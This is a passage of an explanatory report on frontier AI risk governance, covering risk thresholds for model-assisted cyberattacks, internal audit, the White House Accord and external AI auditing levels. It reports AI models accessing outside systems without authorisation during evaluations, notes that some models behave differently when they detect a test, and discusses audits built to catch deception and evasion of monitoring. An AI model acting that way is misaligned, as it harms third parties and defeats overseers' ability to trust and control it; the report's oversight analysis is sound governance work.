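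Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, the developer must protect it from theft at a certain security level to keep the annual chance of it causing $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They suggest choosing the score that triggers protection with the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see their colleagues' estimates and revise their own. The experts might decide which task a model would have to complete to raise a gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.

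Another advantage is that developers can do most of this work before they train the model. A company that has already spent heavily on training and promised customers a release date will be tempted to find the risk acceptable. Setting the risk tolerance in advance makes it harder to give in to that temptation, as it does for medical-device makers that set a pass mark before they test.

The main objection is that the estimates are too uncertain. If the experts' figure for each of the three steps in the hospital attack could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true number of successful attacks could be anywhere from one to 64 a year. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose the more convenient estimates. It might also trust its calculation so much that it ignored risks the calculation left out.

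Uncertainty in risk estimates is a good reason not to rely on a single number, but capability thresholds do not remove that uncertainty. A company that releases a Tier 2 model with certain safeguards still accepts some number of attacks, even if it never estimates how many. An explicit estimate lets others question the assumptions behind it. The best approach is probably to use both, with a rough estimate to guide the choice of safeguards and a simple capability threshold that triggers them even if the estimated risk is low.

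Researchers have begun to test whether such estimates are practical. The 2026 survey by Ziosi and colleagues describes a method that divides an attack into steps, estimates how well criminals do without AI, and uses test results to estimate how much a model would help at each step. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft, and that until they do, developers should publish their own tolerances and consult the public. One example in the paper is a tolerance of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That could mean about one such attack a decade, and people who depend on the local hospital might reasonably want a stricter limit.

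### Profiles and the EU code of practice

Other proposals adapt a general framework without requiring numbers. NIST's generative AI profile lists easier cyberattacks as a risk. It also addresses how people use and misuse a model, and suggests outside assessment and monitoring after release. A developer that followed it would be more likely to notice the danger to hospitals, but would still have to decide how many attacks were acceptable.

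Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written a more detailed voluntary profile for general-purpose models, based on the same NIST framework. It advises developers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to set thresholds for risks they will not accept. It also makes the original developer responsible for tasks that companies building on the model lack the information to do. For example, a small firm that builds a hospital chatbot on someone else's model can't investigate what the model learned about hacking.

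The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. It applies to the most capable models and singles out the same four risks as OpenAI's framework. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR (2025) notes in its sample framework that signatories commit to going beyond best practice.

The code keeps much of the process in general risk standards. Developers must identify risks, model how they could lead to harm, estimate them, compare them with criteria set in advance and give their reasons for releasing a model. The estimate can be a score, a probability distribution or a matrix that combines likelihood and impact. This flexibility is useful for risks that are hard to quantify, such as manipulation. But a matrix might label the hospital risk "likely" and "moderate" whether the model led to one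 extra attack a year or six.

The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model's capabilities, and safeguards that people learn to get around. If tests suggest that the safeguards stop 90% of attackers, the developer might assume 80% when deciding whether to release, which would change the decision in the example. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left out such margins. OpenAI's newer framework includes them but does not specify their size.

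### Where experts still lack answers

All these proposals depend on knowledge that may not exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts the difficulties into those where experts lack a scientific consensus, those where AI does not fit established risk management, and those where companies do not apply what is already known. The distinction matters because a standards committee can write down a scientific consensus only if one already exists.

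One scientific problem is the reliability of capability tests. Testers may give a model fewer attempts or worse tools than a criminal would. A standard can require testers to record these conditions, but researchers still have to find out which conditions produce results that best predict real attacks.

Experts also disagree about how much access outside testers need. A tester who can only send questions to the model may miss dangers that its training data or inner workings would reveal. But broader access makes it easier for someone to steal the model or leak trade secrets. Proposals include letting testers work in a secure facility, though it isn't clear how to protect both the developer's secrets and the testers' methods.

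Adding up different risks is harder for a frontier AI developer than for an airline because the harms are less alike. An airline can compare an engine failure with a landing-gear failure because both may kill passengers, but a frontier developer would have to combine attacks on hospitals, election manipulation and privacy violations. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly accept or reject each risk separately, so a model could pass every threshold even though its total risk was too high.

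Safety cases may not transfer well to AI either. Engineers developed them for mature technologies whose dangers they understood. If an AI developer has overlooked a risk, a well-argued safety case may only make people more confident in the wrong conclusion. Safety cases can still be useful for specific claims, such as that criminals can't easily remove a model's safeguards, because critics can examine the evidence.

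Other problems need effort more than research. For example, companies could agree on a common baseline for marginal risk and explain how they decide to use a model internally before its release. Internal use matters because developers often use their most advanced models before anyone else can.

### California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

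The law doesn't name any standards that companies must follow or set an acceptable level of risk. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If each hospital attack in the example cost $50 million and injured nobody, 100 attacks a year would cost $5 billion but still fall outside this definition.

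Some companies keep a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework serves as its framework under the act (SB 53), while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go further. OpenAI similarly distinguishes its Frontier Governance Framework from its Preparedness Framework. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may therefore be harder to enforce under SB 53. Anthropic argues that the law at least stops companies from quietly abandoning the transparency practices it covers.

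The frameworks discuss standards only briefly. OpenAI writes that ISO 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and frontier safety laws inform its approach to safety risks, but doesn't explain which parts it adopted or where it departed from them. Google DeepMind's safety framework names no ISO or NIST standard, although it now uses terms that risk managers would recognise, such as inherent risk, residual risk and risk acceptance.

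OpenAI is much more specific about information security. It names four ISO standards that its programme aligns with, and reports ISO 27001 certification and regular outside audits. Information security has had a certifiable international standard since 2005, and many auditors know how to check a company against it, but no comparable standard exists yet for deciding whether a model will help an unacceptable number of criminals attack hospitals.

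## Internal control and internal audit in frontier AI companies

A frontier safety framework reduces risk only if the developer follows it, which can mean delaying a model that customers are waiting for. Somebody inside the company therefore has to check that staff ran the tests they promised and that the safeguards work. Banks and other large companies already employ people to do this. In September 2026, six AI companies told the White House they would do something similar for their most advanced models.

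### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, divides internal control and internal audit among three groups in its Three Lines Model. In a bank, the first line is the loan officers and their managers, who take the risks and are responsible for controlling them. The second line might be a risk department that advises the loan officers, monitors their lending and challenges decisions that look unwise. Both lines belong to management. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board. External auditors and regulators are outside the three lines and are more independent than internal audit.

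"Internal audit" here means something narrower than any check a company makes on itself. A safety team that tests a model is not internal audit if it works for the managers who want to release the model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, also distinguishes the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are, from the head of internal audit, who tells the board how far to trust that account. For example, the risk officer might report that a new model is unlikely to help hackers, and the head of internal audit might warn that the method behind that estimate is flawed.

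Boards need a second opinion because most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives. An executive who wants to release a model next month has little reason to dwell on a doubtful test result.

Nobody knows exactly where the model came from, but it became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), which uses the model's older name in its title.

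### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett's 2022 article suggests how AI companies could adopt the three lines model. The first line would start with the senior researchers who lead individual projects at a research laboratory, or with the managers in charge of each AI product at a large technology company. Responsibility would rise through middle managers to the executives who run research or product development. The second line would help the first line comply with laws and ethical principles, and internal audit would keep its usual role.

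The 2023 article concentrates on the third line, internal audit. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can find out whether staff skipped a required test, such as one of the model's hacking ability. Internal auditors could also ask whether the test predicts what the model will do outside the laboratory, whether the engineers who built the model judged the results, and which other dangers nobody tested for. They could attend the meeting where staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue, because everyone else there has a reason to avoid an expensive pause.

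Internal audit could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. If an engineer thinks a model is dangerous and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who objects, the engineer needs to be able to tell someone who doesn't report to the research lead.

Schuett gives OpenAI's board as an example of a badly informed board. It dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon had to take him back. Some directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett cautions that many details are not public and that it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

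Internal audit has drawbacks too. It slows work down, and senior managers can capture it, for example by influencing the choice of auditors. It also depends on auditors who know enough about AI to recognise bad practices.

At the time, frontier developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. Schuett based this finding on public information and acknowledged that companies might have such structures under other names. The 2022 article notes, however, that big technology companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, did seem to have internal audit, though an audit department that checks advertising revenue doesn't necessarily look at AI models. The finding is therefore best read as a lack of public evidence that internal auditors were checking the safety of frontier models.

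### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The accord, which is two pages long according to Infosecurity Magazine, commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of controls and audits.

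First, each company will have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Second, an internal team will check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board will oversee this work and receive reports from the people doing it.

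Much of this resembles how large American companies control their accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess every year whether its internal control over financial reporting works, and to publish their conclusion. Most use the COSO framework for this assessment. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. Other sections set rules for the board's audit committee and require the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports personally.

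The table compares the structure of the three arrangements. Their similarity does not prove that the people who drafted the Accord had either of the other two in mind.

| White House Accord | Three Lines Model | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls over models | First line, with help from the second | Controls over financial reporting, which managers maintain and assess (section 404(a)) |
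| Internal team that checks the controls | Second or third line, depending on whom it reports to | Staff who test controls for the managers' yearly assessment (common practice, not a separate duty under section 404) |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | External assurance, outside the three lines | Outside auditor's opinion on the controls (section 404(b)) |
| Independent committee of the board | Governing body | Audit committee (section 301) |

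The second row is the least certain. The Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the board committee receive reports from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators", so the signatories may have meant the internal team to be internal audit. But they also made the team responsible for ensuring that "any issues are remediated", which is normally management's job. If the team redesigns a faulty network filter in March, it can't give an independent opinion on that filter in June. A company could avoid this by having its engineers make the repair and the team confirm that it worked. It would also have to let the team report to the board committee without going through the executives.

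The third row omits a difference in what outsiders learn. Investors can read the auditor's opinion on a listed company's controls, but none of the Accord's four commitments includes publishing the results. Neither a favourable opinion on the controls nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that a model is safe.

### The first deadlines

The Accord contained no dates, but the six companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for these controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

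The companies set a date for forming internal teams, which suggests that some of them did not yet have one that fitted the Accord. Schuett's finding therefore no longer describes what frontier developers have promised, but it may still describe how some of them work.

The auditors are due a month before the standards, which is an awkward order. An auditor can use that month to get to know the company and warn it if a proposed standard would be impossible to check. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later be judging its own work. For similar reasons, Sarbanes-Oxley bars the auditors of listed companies from designing their clients' financial information systems.

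In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so one company's might be much stricter than another's. *EUA*, a Brazilian news report from TNOnline, reports that the signatories have agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls.

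### One control worked through

The Accord's most specific promise is that companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Several signatories had recently encountered this problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

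A payment control shows what an auditor would normally look for. Suppose a company requires a second manager to approve every payment above $10,000, and makes 1,200 such payments a year. The auditor gets the list of payments from the bank, picks 60 at random and checks that each has two approvals. If 5% of the payments lacked the second approval, there would be about a 4% chance that all 60 had both approvals.

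Under the rules for financial reporting, a control is deficient if its design or operation does not allow staff to prevent or detect errors in the accounts in time. If a manager can avoid a required second approval by splitting an $18,000 payment into two of $9,000, the control's design is deficient. If the design is sound but staff ignore the control, its operation is deficient. The most serious kind of deficiency is a material weakness, which leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material error in time. The error need not have happened yet. A company with even one material weakness can't report that its controls are effective.

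To apply this to AI, the developer first has to turn the Accord's sentence into rules that someone can check. It might adopt these four:

- Before a model starts any task in which it can use other computers, a named person approves a list of the systems it may reach.
- The network blocks everything else.
- Software that the model cannot alter records every attempt to reach a system.
- If the model tries to reach a system that isn't on the list, an alert goes within five minutes to someone who can stop it.

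The design would be deficient if a list could read "any system the task requires", since that would rule out nothing. If an auditor sampled 60 tasks and found three that started without an approved list, that would be a deficiency in operation. A more serious deficiency would be records that covered the company's own data centre but not the computers it rents elsewhere, because the developer might never learn of an intrusion.

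By analogy, a material weakness would be a gap in controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a model does serious damage to someone else's system and the developer fails to prevent or notice it in time. The developer would have to define "serious". Accountants often start from a figure such as 5% of pre-tax profit and adjust it, but a threshold based on profit would be a poor guide here, since an intrusion that costs the developer nothing could still shut down a hospital.

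The auditor could check the lists and records much as it would check payments. To test the block and the alert, it could set up harmless dummy systems that are not on the list and have a model try to reach them. If the model makes 300 attempts and the network blocks them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. But if models in ordinary use make 100 such attempts a day, a failure rate of just under 1% would still let nearly one a day through. The test also covers only the attempts that the auditor thought of, and a more capable model might find another way.

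Payment controls are easier to specify than controls on a model's access, because a payment either has a second approval or does not. Whether a model's access was "intended" can depend on what the user wanted. If a customer asks a model to find a cheap flight, the customer presumably wants it to visit airlines' websites, but not to try a password it has found on one of them. A list of approved websites settles many cases, but it can't distinguish these two, because the airline's website would be on the list in both.

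Payments also appear in bank records that the company does not control, so an auditor will notice if one is missing from the company's books. Computer access has no equivalent of a bank statement, so an intrusion that the developer's software failed to record may not appear on any list. The number of disclosed intrusions is therefore only a minimum. An auditor would learn more from how each one was discovered. A developer that spotted an intrusion within an hour has better controls than one that heard about it from the victim a month later.

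The difference is one of degree, because dishonest employees also look for ways around payment controls, and two managers can collude. Auditors of listed companies have spent years checking who can log in to accounting systems and who approved that access. Much of this experience would help in checking the approved lists and the records, but it would be less useful for predicting what a new model will try.

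### COSO's guidance and the Justice Department's

COSO has issued guidance on applying its internal control framework to generative AI, which is most directly useful to an organisation that uses a language model in its own work, for example to match invoices with payments. A developer could also apply the framework's five components to the access control. The control environment would include whether managers praise or punish an engineer who stops a test, and monitoring would include the auditor's dummy systems. But the developer would first have to make the safety of other people's systems one of its objectives, as with ISO 31000 and the solvent factory.

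When American prosecutors decide whether to charge a company or how to settle a case, they consider its compliance programme, meaning the rules, training and checks it uses to keep to the law. The National Law Review's *Building an AI Governance Program* lists questions about AI that were already in prosecutors' general guidance. They include whether controls ensure that the technology is used only for its intended purposes, and what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess the AI.

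On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance specifically for companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the department's AI task force, encouraged companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor their impact in real time and welcome independent testing. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memorandum cites the Accord. Companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorised to do, which tools they use to track and reduce risks, and how managers find out about incidents and respond to them.

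Technical permissions, such as an approved list, and model instructions to follow the law are not enough by themselves to show that a developer's programme works. The developer would have a stronger case if it also had records that someone reads and evidence that managers acted on the alerts.

The memorandum creates no new legal obligations and does not require any particular testing method or record-keeping. Unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. They may credit a company for a programme that failed to prevent misconduct, particularly if the company detected the problem early enough to fix and report it.

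The guidance gives a developer a reason to check its records, because finding evidence of an intrusion and reporting it promptly counts in its favour. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge by keeping no records could count as wilful blindness. However, the guidance matters only when prosecutors are investigating a possible crime, and a company can have very poor controls for years without being investigated.

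### Can voluntary controls work?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it adds no regulatory requirements. A company that ignores it faces embarrassment, while a listed company that ignores section 404 faces action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Executives who knowingly certify false financial reports can go to prison.

The Accord may still have some indirect legal effect. Besides the prosecutors' guidance, the SEC can act against misleading public statements, and The National Law Review notes that the agency has made exaggerated claims about AI an examination priority. A listed developer that told investors its models were under tight control, while knowing they were not, would be taking a legal risk. If a company wrote the Accord's controls into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, state law would also require it to follow them. The signatories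 acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations.

The lack of published criteria is a more serious problem, and legal force alone would not solve it. When Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, the COSO framework was already ten years old and accounting standards were much older, so managers and auditors knew what they were measuring against. Business Standard observes that the Accord specifies no common testing method, so one auditor might accept an access control that blocks 99% of attempts while another might insist on 99.99%. The companies can reply that they have promised to develop standards together and that waiting for perfect ones would delay useful checks. This is reasonable for the first year, when an auditor could at least find out whether each company follows its own rules, but it would not justify having no common criteria by the end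 of 2027.

Critics can also point out that the Three Lines Model is most common in banks, where it did not prevent past scandals and crises. Schuett cites an analysis by Arndorfer and Minto of why it failed in financial firms. The first line had incentives to put profit ahead of safety. The second line was often too close to the people it was supposed to challenge, and often lacked the skills to do so. The quality of internal audit depended on the individuals who did it.

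At an AI developer, a safety researcher with shares in the company may benefit from an early release as much as the engineers do. Second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. If a project leader hands over 20 clean test records and withholds two worrying ones, every later report to the board may repeat the omission. Several layers of checking can then create a false sense of security, because each group assumes that another has looked at the original evidence.

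Defenders of the model can reply that the banks may have applied it badly. Schuett accepts that nobody has good evidence on whether the model as a whole reduces risk, but finds some evidence for internal audit. In one study of multinational companies in Germany, which surveyed 37 heads of internal audit, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The study was small and measured perceptions, and an AI laboratory differs a lot from a factory or a sales office. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud.

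The banks' experience is a reason to be strict about who audits and what they can see. An AI developer could let its internal auditors read the original test records without asking the project leader, make their pay independent of release dates, and have them meet the board committee without executives present. None of this requires agreement on how safe a model must be, so companies could do it before their standards are ready.

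## Financial audit as a model for auditing frontier AI

The White House Accord commits its signatories to an independent external auditor or evaluator but does not specify what the auditor should do. Financial audit is an obvious model. Since the 19th century, auditors have examined companies' confidential records, such as bank statements, and published opinions on their accounts. Investors rely on these opinions without seeing the records themselves.

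Those opinions are useful partly because of conditions that individual auditors do not control. Auditors have accounting rules to audit against, a way to decide which errors matter, and established methods of sampling. They must be independent of their clients, a public body oversees them, and investors can sue them for bad work. Frontier AI has weak counterparts to some of these and none to others.

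### Which errors matter

If the furniture shop reports its unsold tables at cost when they would now sell for less, its auditor can point to the rule it broke. No comparable rule states how much help with hacking an AI model may give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than 20 organisations, finds no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. An auditor can instead judge a developer against the law, good industry practice or the developer's own policies. But a developer whose policies say only that it has "thought about safety" would easily pass an audit against them.

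No large company's accounts are perfect, so auditors focus on material errors, meaning those that could affect a reader's decisions. Suppose a company earns $100 million before tax, and its auditor sets the materiality threshold at 5% of that, or $5 million. The auditor finds that the company overvalued its stock by $2 million, left out $1.5 million in unpaid bills, and counted $1.8 million of next year's profit in this year's. Each error is below the threshold, but together they overstate profit by $5.3 million. If the company refuses to correct them, the auditor can't give the accounts a clean opinion.

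This works because all three errors are in dollars and affect the same profit figure. By contrast, a model might in one year give 50,000 people wrong cooking times, reveal 200 private addresses, and help one criminal shut down a hospital's network. These failures have no common unit. The attack on the hospital may matter more than all the other failures combined, and millions of good answers do not cancel it out.

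Accountants also recognise that a small error can be material, for example if it hides a bribe or makes a loss look like a profit. Financial auditors consider such cases in addition to a numerical threshold, but for frontier AI they are the main concern. An auditor of frontier AI would therefore need a list of failures that are serious even if they happen once, and acceptable rates for other failures.

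### Three thousand tests without a failure

Financial auditors rarely check every transaction, and AI auditors can't test every possible request. Suppose an auditor gives a model 3,000 tests and it passes them all. If the model's true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But if people use the model ten million times, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. That might be tolerable if the failures are wrong cooking times, but not if they are help with attacks on hospitals. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the auditor would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

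The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests come from people trying to misuse the model, and the model helps with half of those requests. If the auditor's tests included no such requests, the model could pass all 3,000 and then fail 50,000 times in ten million uses, five times the supposed maximum.

Financial auditors partly solve this problem by, for example, checking every invoice above $1 million and sampling the rest. An AI auditor could similarly test dangerous requests separately and in much larger numbers. However, unlike invoices, which don't change when an auditor reads them, some models behave differently when they detect a test.

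Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, but it does not guarantee that the questions are good. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a computer simulation of the AI market and found that secrecy brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few.

### Independence, oversight and liability

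Financial auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. In the United States, they may not sell most kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit, and the lead audit partner must hand over to someone else after five years. The EU generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions.

AI evaluators have begun to write similar rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1 that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Many of the best-qualified people own such shares because they used to work for a frontier developer, so the proposal would let them do specialised technical work on an audit if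 they disclosed their holdings.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, and can fine them or bar them from that work. Nobody has comparable powers over AI auditors. The British and American government institutes test models but do not inspect other testers.

Liability gives auditors another reason to be careful. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed after its failures at Enron. An AI auditor could face losses far larger than its fee, for example if it charged $500,000 to examine a model that went on to cause $1 billion in damage. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might sensibly turn down the most dangerous systems, which most need checking. They favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as the auditor or the developer can still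 be held liable.

### Assurance on things other than accounts

Accountants have an international standard for checking claims that are not about past financial results. ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers subjects as different as carbon emissions and data security. It sets out how to plan the work, gather evidence and report a conclusion, but not what to measure. The auditor needs "suitable" criteria to determine that, and they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

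ISAE 3000 allows limited assurance as well as the reasonable assurance that a financial audit provides. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong.

Suppose a developer claims that it tested all 50 of its models for hacking ability before release. For reasonable assurance, an auditor might compare all 50 release dates with the original test records. For limited assurance, it might interview the staff responsible and check a few releases. But if the developer claimed that its models were "safe", the auditor should decline the job until the developer explained what it meant, which would discourage vague claims.

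Some auditors already use ISAE 3000 for AI. In 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published criteria for AI cloud services that auditors can check under ISAE 3000, and the German institute of auditors published its own standard on auditing AI systems in 2023. Accounting firms have also used ISAE 3000 for the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. These audits cover algorithms that recommend posts and videos.

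No frontier developer appears to have published an ISAE 3000 opinion on the dangers of a model. One obstacle is the lack of suitable criteria. Another is that the standard requires auditors to follow rules on ethics and quality control at least as strict as those for accountants. Accounting firms already meet this requirement but know less about AI than small research groups, which would have to build a system for meeting it.

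### Four levels of AI assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by a third party with deep, secure access to confidential information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, such as a claim that it ran a certain test, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, including whether the test was adequate. This evaluation prevents a developer from passing by claiming very little.

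The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has checked rather than taken on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of a model, reads selected documents and interviews key staff. | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. | Staff may not follow the documents, or the company may have undisclosed systems. |
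| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months. The auditor sees some of the model's inner workings, samples of training records and reports of past incidents, and interviews staff in several departments. | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. | Problems may lie outside the sample, or the company may be committing sophisticated fraud. |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years. The auditor has full access to models and relevant staff, and monitors systems continuously. | The company has not trained any undisclosed model above an agreed size. | Someone may have tampered with the monitoring or the hardware. |
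| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous. Several independent teams check the hardware and make unannounced inspections. | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat. | The company may have found an entirely new way to evade the checks. |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 are mainly for catching mistakes and sloppiness, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also for catching deception. Financial audits have a weak record of detecting fraud, although much of the public assumes they rule it out. AAL-4 therefore draws on arms control as well as accounting, and could one day help the United States and China check that both are keeping an AI agreement.

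In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

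The levels make it harder to pass off a three-week test as a full investigation. But they measure how closely the auditor examined the company, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that the company's safeguards are very poor. Customers might easily mistake the level for a safety rating, much as buyers take an ISO 9001 certificate as a judgment of a company's products.

### Why audit the company as well as the model?

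If an auditor tests a developer's public chatbot and finds that it refuses every request for help with hacking, the finding may be correct and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The developer may have a more capable model with fewer safeguards that only its own staff use. Engineers may loosen a filter or connect the chatbot to a new tool the week after the audit. The same model may become dangerous inside an agent that carries out a long series of steps, each of which looks harmless. The chatbot's filters also don't protect against misuse if a thief can copy the underlying model from a poorly protected server and run it without them.

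An auditor judging the company's overall risk therefore has to examine its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware records can reveal things that the company forgot to mention or chose to hide. If a developer's chips ran for 100 million hours and its disclosed projects account for only 80 million, the auditor should ask how the other 20 million were used. Financial auditors make a similar check when they count the tables in a furniture shop's warehouse and compare the total with the shop's books.

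Financial auditors also examine the controls that produced the figures. But accounts cover a year that has ended, while an AI system may change the day after the auditor signs the report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and want the conclusion to lapse if those conditions change. Auditors would monitor fast-changing settings automatically, review major releases as they happened, and examine things that change more slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year.

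If a company refuses to let a financial auditor see important records, the auditor may have to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Under the proposal, AI auditors would similarly draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer denied them access without a good reason.

### What the proposal needs to succeed

Brundage and colleagues list four conditions for success. Standards must be strict enough to be meaningful but flexible enough to keep up with AI. There must also be many more auditors, stronger incentives for developers to take part, and better technology for the two upper levels, such as records of chip use that nobody can secretly alter.

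The shortage of auditors is severe. The proposal estimates that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI in January. It suggests accrediting auditors and training academics to work on audits part-time. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably do some of the auditing. These contributors have a stake in the idea, but also more experience of the work than most people.

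Developers may volunteer for audits to win customers or get cheaper insurance, and governments could require audits before buying AI for health or defence. But a careless developer can forgo these benefits to avoid the expense of an audit, so a legal requirement would work better. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

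The Illinois law should create steady demand for auditors and give them time to train. But to learn of important changes between the yearly audits, auditors will also need the kind of monitoring that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

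Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that METR may publicly question these redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

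Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help criminals or competitors, so the company shares the details with evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Financial audits work the same way. METR's access seems to go beyond AAL-1, the level at which Brundage and colleagues place METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report. It falls short of AAL-3, which requires full access to the models, including their architecture.

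Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Both kinds of examiner can follow decisions as managers make them instead of reading about them months later. But bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed, and it can only publish what it finds.

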